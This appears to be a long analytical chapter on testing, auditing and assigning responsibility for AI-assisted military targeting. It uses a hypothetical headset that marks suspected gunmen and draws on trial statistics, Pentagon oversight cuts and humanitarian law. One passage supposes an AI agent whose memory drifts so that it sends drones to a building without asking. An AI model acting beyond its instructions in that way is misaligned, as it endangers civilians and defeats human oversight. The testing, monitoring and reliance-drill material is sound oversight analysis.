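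The leader could take on this role, but only with access to more than the agent's summary. Madison and colleagues describe a practice that might help, the back briefing, in which subordinates explain to their commander in detail how they plan to carry out an order, including the route and the risks. If the agent marks the chosen window on the leader's display before the drone takes off, the leader has a chance to see that it is in the wrong building. Repeating "check the upstairs room" would not reveal that mistake. The agent's report afterwards should also name the building, for example "second house from the corner", so that the leader can compare it with the street.

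## Testing and auditing the system

Assurance is the structured evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. Most of it should exist before a squad leader first puts on the headset, so that the army discovers faults, such as drones reporting on the wrong building, in trials rather than on operations.

A test shows how one version of a system behaved in the conditions the testers chose. To certify a system, someone with authority formally declares that it meets a list of requirements, so a certificate is no more reliable than the list and the tests behind it. Auditors examine records of what a system and its users did. If the records are good, they can establish why a leader fired at a particular window, but not how often the same thing would happen in another town.

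*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes assurance as a case made of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the squad leader's display, one claim might be that it wrongly marks no more than 1 unarmed resident in 1,000 in daylight. The evidence might come from a trial with actors in a training village. The case would also need an argument that the actors are enough like the residents of the next real town for the result to apply there. This argument is easy to leave out because a thick file of test results looks convincing without it.

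### Three standards of trustworthiness

People in the Pentagon disagree about what the claims should be. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes three competing definitions of trustworthy AI.

Engineers and programme managers in the Pentagon's research office want technical assurance. They test, mostly in laboratories, whether an enemy could tamper with the training data or break into the software. Plummer expects this approach to produce systems that are secure but brittle, or that never reach soldiers. A recogniser could pass every such test and still draw its boxes too late for a leader with two seconds to decide.

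Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers care more about whether the AI can explain its output, whether a human takes part in the decision and whether the system works with allies' systems. Plummer thinks these requirements mainly ensure that someone can be blamed when things go wrong. That seems a little unfair, since legal rules also protect the resident in the window, whom nobody consults about the headset. But a compliance officer can record that a human approves every shot even when the human has no time to check anything.

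Soldiers want equipment that is reliable, easy to use and still works when the network is poor. Plummer wants their judgment to be decisive, and proposes that Congress require a formal assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production. The assessment would cover, for example, whether the AI reduces the user's mental load and whether it fails gracefully. The IVAS programme, which never set a minimum level of soldier acceptance, could have benefited from such an assessment. However, soldiers can't see whether someone has tampered with a model, and they rarely find out whether a box they ignored was right.

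Each group should probably have a veto. Soldiers' distrust should be enough to stop a headset, but soldiers' trust, a clean security scan or a lawyer's signature shouldn't be enough on its own to approve one. The drawback is delay, which is Plummer's main complaint about the current system. Soldiers may be left with paper maps for another ten years if the army waits for everyone to agree.

### How many trials it takes

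Suppose a system does its job correctly with probability R each time. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is R to the power of n. Testers who want confidence C that the true reliability is at least R need enough trials to make that chance no larger than 1 − C, so

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. A system that was only 99% reliable would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence that the system is more reliable than that. Testers who want to allow one failure need more trials.

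| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last row applies to the busy town, where the recogniser must wrongly mark no more than about 1 resident in 1,000 for 95% of its boxes to be right. To show that it meets this limit, testers would have to put 2,995 different unarmed people in front of the headset without a red box appearing.

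A good system can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. A system that is 99.5% reliable fails half as often as the 99% requirement permits, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials. After a failure at trial 200, the programme's managers will be tempted to extend the test to 473 trials and allow one failure. If they decide this only after seeing the failure, the chance of passing a system that is only 99% reliable rises from 5% to about 7.5%, so they have to choose the rule before testing starts.

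The same formula works for breakdowns. To show that a headset has a 95% chance of surviving a 72-hour mission, an army needs 59 headsets to complete one each without failing. Nine headsets in the same rain with the same software are closer to one trial than to nine, so seven missions by a nine-soldier squad would not supply the 59 trials needed. Similarly, 299 images of one coat on a hook count as roughly one trial of the recogniser.

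Testers can run a recogniser on thousands of stored pictures overnight, so even 2,995 trials are feasible if the pictures exist. They can't run trials with soldiers this way, because soldiers get tired and need a new situation each time.

### Why good results can stop being valid

A large number of trials doesn't help if they don't reflect the conditions of combat. Suppose a system is right 99.9% of the time in clear air and 90% in smoke. In a trial with smoke in 5% of the runs, it would score 99.4%. In a battle with smoke half the time, the same equipment would be right about 95% of the time, so it would make roughly eight times as many mistakes. Testers therefore have to deliberately sample the conditions of combat. If they want 299 clean trials for each of the eight combinations of day or night, town or forest, and clear air or smoke, they need 2,392 in total.

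The trials also have to include soldiers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. In the case of the broom, only a trial with both the software and the squad leader would have exposed the problem.

A software update can then make the results out of date. If developers replace the recognition model, the 299 trials will have tested software that is no longer in use. With daily updates like Anduril's, even one-minute trials would be a burden, because repeating all 299 would take about five hours before any soldier tried the new version.

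Not every update needs the full set of trials. A new recognition model shouldn't require another rain test, although it might drain the battery faster. Changes that look cosmetic are harder to judge. A brighter box doesn't alter the recogniser's accuracy, but soldiers may follow it more readily, so the evidence on how they use the display no longer applies. An army needs to agree beforehand on a list of the tests each type of change requires.

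### A test sequence for the squad leader's display

The Pentagon already has rules for much of this. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. A 2025 Department of Defense guidebook covers developmental testing, done earlier, while engineers are still changing the design. The sequence below follows the manual in places and adds figures for the squad leader's case.

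The army first writes down what the leader may use the display for, and where. It might allow the leader to use the red box as a prompt to look again at people within 100 metres, in towns, by day and at dusk. It might forbid treating a window without a box as empty. Without this written record, testers don't know which conditions to sample, and after an accident a supplier can say that nobody should have used the headset that way.

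Next, testers check the individual parts: the battery in the cold, the radio behind walls and the markers while the wearer turns. For the recogniser, the manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, containing both unfamiliar examples and ones like the training data. Keeping test data from the developer protects much better against a model that has learned the answers than keeping it from outsiders, as EdgeRunner AI did with its test questions. Under the manual, testers should also consider how compressing a model to fit different hardware affects it.

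Squads then use the headset in staged encounters with gunmen, residents holding brooms and friendly soldiers, and in empty rooms. Each squad does some trials with the headset and some with its old equipment, and half the squads start with the headset so that practice doesn't favour either. The testers count wrongful shots and missed gunmen, and time each decision. They also check, as the manual requires, whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

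This stage takes a long time. If squads wrongly shoot in 10% of encounters without the headset and 5% with it, testers need about 435 encounters with the headset and 435 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A squad that completes 12 encounters a day would need more than two months of trials. The number needed is actually higher, because encounters involving the same squad aren't independent.

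The testers then repeat some encounters with jammed radios, false positions, decoys and patterns that fool the recogniser. The manual calls for tests against tampering with training data and attempts to evade detection. The formula for the number of trials is little help here, because an enemy doesn't pick conditions at random and will try another kind of decoy if the display handles the first one 299 times. The testers would learn more by giving a team of attackers a month and a budget, and reporting how much of each they needed to make the display fail.

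Before the squad trials begin, the army also has to set stopping rules. It could decide, for example, not to buy the headset if squads shoot more residents with it than without it, or if more than one soldier in ten feels ill after six hours. It might also switch off the red box, but leave the map on, in any unit where the box marks a friendly soldier twice in a month. People who have spent years and a billion dollars on a headset will find reasons to excuse a bad result, so they should commit to the rules before they see the results.

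If the headset passes, a few units get it first. The manual requires support for monitoring systems in service. This includes detecting changes in the incoming data promptly and being able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Monitoring is difficult when nobody on patrol knows whether a box was right, but indirect signs can help. If a squad enters a new town and its displays show three times as many boxes an hour, there may be more gunmen, or local clothes may be causing the recogniser to make errors. Either way, someone should look at the images before the next patrol.

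Finally, the army repeats the relevant tests after an update, a new sensor or a move to a very different place. The full sequence could take a year. A map display needs fewer of these tests than the red box does, and an army already at war might accept more risk with both. But it should then issue the headset with a list of the tests it skipped.

### The Pentagon's test office

The manual doesn't cover generative AI, including language models, but is due to be updated when test procedures for it mature. The manual probably covers the recogniser that produces the red box, but it doesn't cover a language model that turns the leader's speech into orders for a drone.

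DOT&E, the office that wrote the manual, also has far fewer people than it had then. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The number of posts later rose to 45, but the recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare team, which would presumably handle a soldier's headset, had gone from 19 posts to 4 and then to 5, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

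The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. A bigger concern for new technology is that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the armed services might use that route to avoid realistic tests.

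The remaining staff took on programmes outside their expertise, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) mentions a particular gap in electronic warfare. Testing a headset that depends on radios and satellite positioning requires that expertise. Staff also had no access to the central, contractor-managed store of test data for about two months, according to a lawmakers' letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). GAO concluded that troops may receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify an actual case. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

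The public will now find it harder to notice such a case. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon took 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports off its public website (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Only people with a military access card can read them. The Pentagon says adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This worry is reasonable and will grow as AI improves. But much of what outsiders know about the failures of IVAS comes from these reports. DOT&E's promise to cover SBMC in future editions will be much less useful to soldiers' families, independent researchers and allied armies if they can't read the reports.

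A GAO review from December 2025 recommended involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly during development and getting continuous input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. According to the lawmakers, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

### Measuring soldiers' trust

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of testing whether AI systems deserve their users' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data that an Army laboratory working for CaTE collected from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The soldiers used or discussed armed drones and four-legged robots with guns, so the work applies only indirectly to a headset.

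The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from civilians. The researchers asked soldiers, for example, whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as covering fire, then checked statistically whether the answers reflected trust. They found four factors. Three were whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, possibly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

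Plummer proposes that Congress require a trust assessment, but the Army has no validated questionnaire for one. The West Point cadets' trust scores also didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. Recordings of behaviour look more promising. The researchers spent a month with soldiers during exercises, using body cameras and microphones to record how the soldiers planned missions, used the machines and talked about them afterwards. They were still analysing the recordings when they published.

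The live-fire event showed how immature the equipment was. It ended when all three drones had broken, and because the robot malfunctioned, only four of six soldiers could adjust its aim and finish a round of practice. A soldier who distrusts a machine after such failures may have good reason to.

### Britain's rules and the problem of agents

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rules on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover AI across the armed forces, from planning to use, and require each part of the organisation to appoint a senior officer accountable for using it responsibly. The appointment makes clear whom to ask about a new radio's AI, but that officer still needs test results to know whether the AI works, just as an American squad leader does.

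AI agents make testing harder for both countries. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents and found eight assumptions behind them, such as that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour. Agents weaken all eight. An agent chooses its own sources and tools, so part of its input doesn't exist until it runs. Each step also depends on the one before, so a small difference at the start can lead to a different plan.

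An agent's memory is the most serious problem for an army that retests only after software updates. Suppose an agent remembers from earlier patrols that the squad leader usually means the nearest building when an order doesn't specify one. After a month, it sends drones there without asking. The army isn't required to retest the agent because its software version hasn't changed, but it no longer behaves as it did in the trial. Wiping its memory before each patrol would restore the tested behavior but make the agent less useful.

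Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrow claims, if the methods mature. For example, an army might show that an agent never sends a drone outside a marked area because separate software blocks the command. It might also measure how much the agent's plans vary when it gets the same order 100 times. They also propose giving evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. That would suit the squad's agent, which the army could retest every 30 days even if nobody has updated it.

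The researchers didn't test any agents. They based their conclusions on comparing documents with the known properties of agents, and on about a dozen interviews with experts they knew personally. Secret programmes may have better methods. The researchers also didn't examine whether a human can supervise an agent effectively, which may be the most important question for a squad leader under fire.

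### NGC2 as an audit case

NGC2, the Army's new command network, shows why an audit needs records. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the official who assessed its security for the Army, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot see what users are doing". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of their actions. Some applications from other companies had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

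Chiulli thought an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone noticing and rated the prototype "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage, in which Chiulli described an apparent rush to add capabilities without actual oversight.

The missing log could matter to a squad. Suppose a marker for an enemy gunman arrives over the network and appears on the window, the leader fires, and the person turns out to be a resident. An analyst, a faulty application or an intruder could have placed the marker. Without a log, investigators couldn't tell which, and they would have little idea what to fix.

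Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the normal development process had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, which supplies part of the software, said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint about access and logging, since a network can run on flawless code and still keep no record of its users.

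Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. By early October the Army was saying it had identified and resolved them, according to Collins (2025). *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a Particle.news summary of press reports, includes a more limited claim from Garciga that most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work.

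Early prototypes normally have security flaws, and the Army deserves credit for the fact that one of its own officials wrote them down so bluntly. The same month, Anduril was advertising that NGC2 had helped howitzer crews fire in seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a gun crew notices speed immediately but can't tell that nobody is keeping a log.

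By August 2026 the Army was vetting software more systematically. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Each application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the network, and security teams kept scanning the applications afterwards. One vendor, Onebrief, says in *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* that it submitted a vulnerability scan and tests of both its code and the running program for independent review.

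In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is good evidence that the monitoring works at least sometimes. Axios doesn't report what the investigators found, so it may have been a false alarm. False alarms are also a problem, because blocking an application that supplies the positions of friendly troops would leave the squad leader with an out-of-date map during a fight.

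None of these accounts mentions whether NGC2 now logs what its users do, which is the most important open question. Scanning the code for known flaws can't show who placed a marker. After soldiers complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves, vendors sensibly changed the system to let them log in once, but if a soldier then hands the tablet to someone else, a log may record the wrong person.

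NGC2 also needed checks beyond security. In the July 2026 desert exercise, soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions but reported overheating, lost connections and applications that didn't show all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The Army decided to expand NGC2 anyway, while dropping components that did badly, and by September the system was replacing an older network at III Armored Corps, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*.

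The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort*). Defense Daily reported that the final version of the 2026 defence bill would withhold half of the programme's money until the Army supplied details on testing and fielding. Withholding money is probably the strongest stopping rule available to outsiders, provided that Congress asks for results as well as plans.

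### What a record of one shot needs

An audit trail is a protected record of what the system sensed and showed and what the user did. To reconstruct a shot at the window, investigators would need at least the following.

| What to record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Images from the headset and rifle sight | Whether the broom was visible |
| Software version, mode and detection threshold | Whether another squad's headsets would have drawn the same box |
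| All detections and scores, including those too low for a box | Whether the software overlooked a person or gave them a low score |
| Friendly positions, their age and the state of each radio link | Whether the check for friendly troops used old data |
| What the display showed | What the leader could see before firing |
| The source of each shared marker | Whether four markers came from one sighting |
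| Button presses, spoken orders and each shot | Whether the leader fired before or after the box appeared |

All the equipment needs an accurate common clock. If the rifle's clock is half a second off, the record could show a leader firing at a box that had not yet appeared. If the leader uses an AI agent, the record should also include the leader's original words and every instruction the agent sent to a drone.

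Language models need particular care because they can answer the same question differently the next day. Investigators can't reliably recover an earlier answer by asking again, so the headset has to save it. In *Trust But Verify*, a US Air Force paper, Perry (2026) finds gaps in how benchmarks evaluate the transparency and accountability of these models, and recommends standard measures that include a score for traceability.

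Even a perfect record can't show what a soldier believed. The tapes from the USS Vincennes, for example, didn't show why an operator misreported the airliner's altitude. A headset might record that the leader's eyes were on the box, but not whether the leader fired because of it.

All this is fairly easy to store. Two cameras, each recording at 2 megabits a second, produce about 130 gigabytes of video in 72 hours, which fits on a small memory card. But sending one minute of video from both cameras, or 30 megabytes, over a radio link of 100 kilobits a second would take 40 minutes, during which the enemy could locate the transmitter. The headset should therefore keep the video until the squad returns.

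The system could still send a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, once a minute. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints would total about 140 kilobytes for the whole mission, and they could be sent with the squad's regular position reports. Nobody could then edit the record after a bad shooting without being detected, although they could still destroy it.

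Saving video only around each shot would take less storage, but it would miss failures in which nobody fires. If a squad walks past a gunman the system failed to mark and no one shoots, no video is saved. It seems better to keep all the video for a few days, then delete whatever no one has requested.

That creates a privacy problem. The record would contain soldiers' private conversations, their mistakes and perhaps where they looked, as well as the faces and homes of residents who never agreed to be recorded. If commanders use it to punish every small error, soldiers will cover the camera. Rules on who may open a record, and why, would help prevent this. A captured headset could be worse, since three days of video would show the enemy the squad's routes, habits and informants. Developers can reduce the danger by encrypting the record so that the headset can add to it but only headquarters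 has the key to read it.

### Reliance drills

An audit trail shows whether soldiers caught the errors that happened to occur, which may be very few. A reliance drill creates errors by deliberately making an AI system worse, to test whether people follow its advice when they would do better alone. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) define the drills this way in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare them to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

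The organisers first choose an error that is neither too obvious nor too trivial. They weigh realism against risk, run the drill, check that it has caused no harm and then help those who missed the error, first with a warning and then with training if necessary. For the squad leader, an instructor might put a red box around an actor with a broom and see whether the leader fires a blank. In some runs, the instructor should also remove the box from an armed actor to see whether the leader misses an unmarked threat.

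In Hunter and colleagues' version, someone who reports every planted mistake passes. A soldier could pass by rejecting everything the display shows. The drill should therefore include plenty of correct boxes and count how many the soldier wrongly dismisses. Hunter and colleagues recognise that people may become too suspicious afterwards, and recommend a debriefing after each drill. They also warn that staff may feel anxious if they expect a trick at any moment.

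Measuring how well a soldier catches errors also takes many trials. A soldier who catches all of 20 planted errors has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 86%. If the real system is wrong once in 100 boxes and the drill matches that rate, the soldier has to judge about 2,000 boxes to meet 20 errors. Planting an error in every fifth box would cut this to 100, but soldiers would soon learn to expect mistakes and pay more attention than they would on patrol. Armies could combine the results of many soldiers to measure how well the training works, but this wouldn't identify which soldiers need more.

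Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic. They may be safe enough in an office, but on patrol they could kill someone. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where time is short, decisions are irreversible and there are few safeguards, all of which apply at the window. They rule out live drills for the command of nuclear weapons, and the same rule makes sense for a squad with loaded rifles. A planted box could get a resident shot, and a hidden one could get a soldier killed. Even a live drill that hurt no one would do damage if soldiers began to wonder whether a real warning was only a test.

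Training drills create a smaller version of this danger. A headset that can show false boxes on command might do so on patrol if someone forgets to switch the function off or an enemy gains control of it. It would be safer to leave the function out of the headset and have the training range's equipment send the false boxes, so that they stop when the squad leaves the range.

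## Who decides and who is responsible

Suppose the false red box appears on a real patrol, where no instructor can intervene. The squad leader fires at the figure in the window and kills a resident holding a broom. People who then ask who is responsible may be asking what caused the death, who made the decision, who is to blame or who is legally liable.

The shot, the software's false box and the order to enter that street all caused the death, since the resident would have lived if any one of them had not happened. Far fewer people made decisions than contributed to the death. The leader decided to fire, and months earlier someone else decided how readily the software should draw a box. Blame depends on what each of them could reasonably have done differently. Liability depends on legal rules and evidence, and it can exist without blame, because a state may owe compensation even when no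 individual deserves punishment for the shot.

Official statements often conflate who decides with who is responsible. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that "a human is always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. This identifies who decides, but blame depends on whether that person had a fair chance to decide well, which the statement doesn't address.

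### When the decision is the soldier's own

Blaming a soldier for firing on an AI system's cue can be justified only if the soldier had time to decide, information beyond the cue, the ability to refuse and an understanding of the system's limits. A soldier who lacked any of these still chose to fire, but the decision was not their own in the sense that blame requires.

A leader can do some of the thinking before the patrol. Three seconds is too short to work out how far to trust a red box, but it may be enough to apply a rule the leader has already thought about, such as never firing on the basis of a box alone. If an army gives its soldiers no such rule, they have to make one up on the spot.

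A leader who has no information beyond the software's cue can only pass on the software's assessment. One way to check for this is to ask whether anything the leader might have seen or heard could have led them to hold fire despite the cue. If the street is full of smoke and the leader has only the cue, nothing could have, and the leader adds little except delay.

Soldiers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If officers investigate every box that a soldier ignored but never one that a soldier followed, refusing becomes the risky choice. A direct order to fire at every box would be worse. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier can't excuse a war crime by citing a manifestly unlawful order.

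To understand the system, the leader needs to know that the software marks long objects and often gets them wrong at dusk, but doesn't need to know how a neural network works. Kahn and colleagues note that a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people who use such systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias.

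All four come in degrees, and having more of one does little to make up for lacking another. A full minute to look won't help a leader who thinks the box means "gunman" when it means "long object". In that case, the people who designed the box and taught its meaning made much of the decision.

The same may be true on a much larger scale. Israel used a system called Lavender to help recommend targets in Gaza, and according to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing the confidence threshold, and the people who chose it may never have looked at the individual targets.

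### Control or judgment

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Madison and colleagues, it rules out machines that apply force with no human control, and a person merely pressing a button is not enough either. The framework they describe also requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene and robust accountability. But they acknowledge that "meaningful" is imprecise. Some states take it to require direct human oversight, while others think control through programming can be enough.

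The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment hours before a shot, whereas control suggests that someone can still change what happens. "Appropriate" also allows the level to vary from one weapon to another.

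Even senior officers can misread the policy. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that it required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 version, says he was "simply wrong". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says the 2023 version kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", still without a clear definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people often use this phrase and "meaningful human control" interchangeably. This adds to the confusion.

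The choice of phrase could matter when a squad leader decides whether to fire at the window. If a commander chooses the street and the hour, writes the rules for opening fire and trains the squad to shoot at the boxes the AI displays, a defender of the American phrase could argue that the commander has already exercised the appropriate level of judgment. Under the stricter reading of meaningful human control, a leader who fires just because a box appeared has no real control, whatever the commander did beforehand.

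The American phrase has one advantage. A ship under attack by 20 missiles can't wait for someone to approve each shot, so it is more honest to say that the useful judgment happened earlier than to claim that a sailor controlled every interception. But when a squad is in a town, the next person in a window may be a resident, and nobody could have judged that in advance. Neither phrase specifies how many seconds the leader needs or what the display has to show, so an army has to specify both itself.

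### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn during use can act in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control. It would then be unfair to hold those people responsible, but nobody else would be responsible either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and that armies therefore shouldn't use a weapon that makes this impossible.

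Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that act on their own. Adapted to a soldier with a display, the argument goes like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a death only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A soldier who acts on a cue that can't be checked in time has neither.
3. The developer and the commander also have neither, because they can't control or foresee what a learned model will do at a particular window.
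4. A machine can't deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the death.

The first premise is plausible if it covers what people should have foreseen as well as what they did. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame the driver for setting off exhausted. Similarly, we can trace a death at the window back to someone who had plenty of time to think.

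Anyone who has seen the software's error rate can foresee a wrongful shooting, even without knowing which resident will be shot. Suppose the software wrongly marks 5% of residents and a brigade's headsets scan 10,000 of them. About 500 residents would be wrongly marked. If soldiers fire at only 1 in 100 of those, the brigade should expect about five wrongful shootings, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

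The second premise leaves out the option of holding fire. A leader who knows that they can't check a cue has a reason not to rely on it, particularly on a street full of families. The premise is much stronger in an ambush, where waiting may get someone in the squad killed, and for a soldier whose instructors said the device could be trusted.

The third premise fits Matthias's machines better than it fits the goggles. A recognition model that stays fixed between updates behaves the same way on patrol as it did in the test, so its developer can measure how often it goes wrong. An AI agent that remembers earlier patrols is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Sparrow argues that a developer who openly states a weapon's limits isn't to blame when the army uses it anyway. That seems right, but it passes the responsibility to the commander who accepted those limits. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair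 to blame a commander for a choice the machine made, but the goggles only draw a box, and the commander decides what soldiers may do about it.

Few people dispute the fourth premise for current systems. Developers can retrain or delete a model, but neither would satisfy the resident's family as a punishment. A company, though, can pay damages and lose contracts.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because the list of people is incomplete. It leaves out the instructor, the official who bought the headset and whoever skipped the test at dusk. The best defence of the argument is probably that each of these people made only a small mistake. We could then blame each of them for a share of the risk and still find nobody whose fault seems as serious as the death. This does happen, in hospitals and on railways too, and we don't usually conclude that nobody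 has to answer for it. A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and the resident died anyway, but it is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, and compensation and an honest investigation can fill part of it.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies the social effects of technology, has the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human nearest to it, even if that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

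One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but Elish thinks the attention to pilot error distracted from how the automation had shaped their skills and the situation they had to take over.

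Blame can easily fall on the squad leader. The leader pulled the trigger, and the supplier has always said that its product only informs the decision. An army that wants to keep buying the headset would also find it convenient to blame one sergeant's poor judgment.

Elish's argument rests on a few well-chosen accidents, so we can't use it to estimate how often the nearest human is wrongly blamed. Sometimes that person is at fault. The argument is also compatible with a responsibility gap. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an organisation under pressure to name someone may pick the person whose part is easiest to see.

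### What the law says about a mistaken shot

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, binds Britain, France, Germany and Australia. The United States never ratified it, although it accepts some of the same rules as customary law. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A single rifle shot can count as an attack. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status.

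When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A leader with three seconds therefore doesn't have to make the checks that a drone operator with ten minutes could. But the duty also falls on planners, who must take precautions in choosing the means of attack. They can hardly excuse a shooting by saying the leader had no time to check if they chose the equipment and tactics that left no time. The box doesn't settle the doubt either, since most boxes in a busy town are wrong.

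War crimes are harder to prove than breaches of these precautions. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. A leader who honestly believed the resident was a gunman didn't intend to attack a civilian, and this can hold even if the belief was careless. National military law can still punish the carelessness. An American soldier, for example, could face charges of dereliction of duty or negligent homicide.

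In 2015, an American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the attack to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target properly. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital.

Command responsibility may not apply if the leader made an honest mistake. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Liability under this article requires a crime by a subordinate, and an honest mistake may not be one. The software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The commander might still have breached the duty to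 take precautions or a national law on neglect of duty.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. But there still has to be a violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake is one. Rules on state immunity also make it hard for the resident's family to sue a foreign government. States sometimes pay without accepting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to give $61.8 million to families of people killed by the USS Vincennes.

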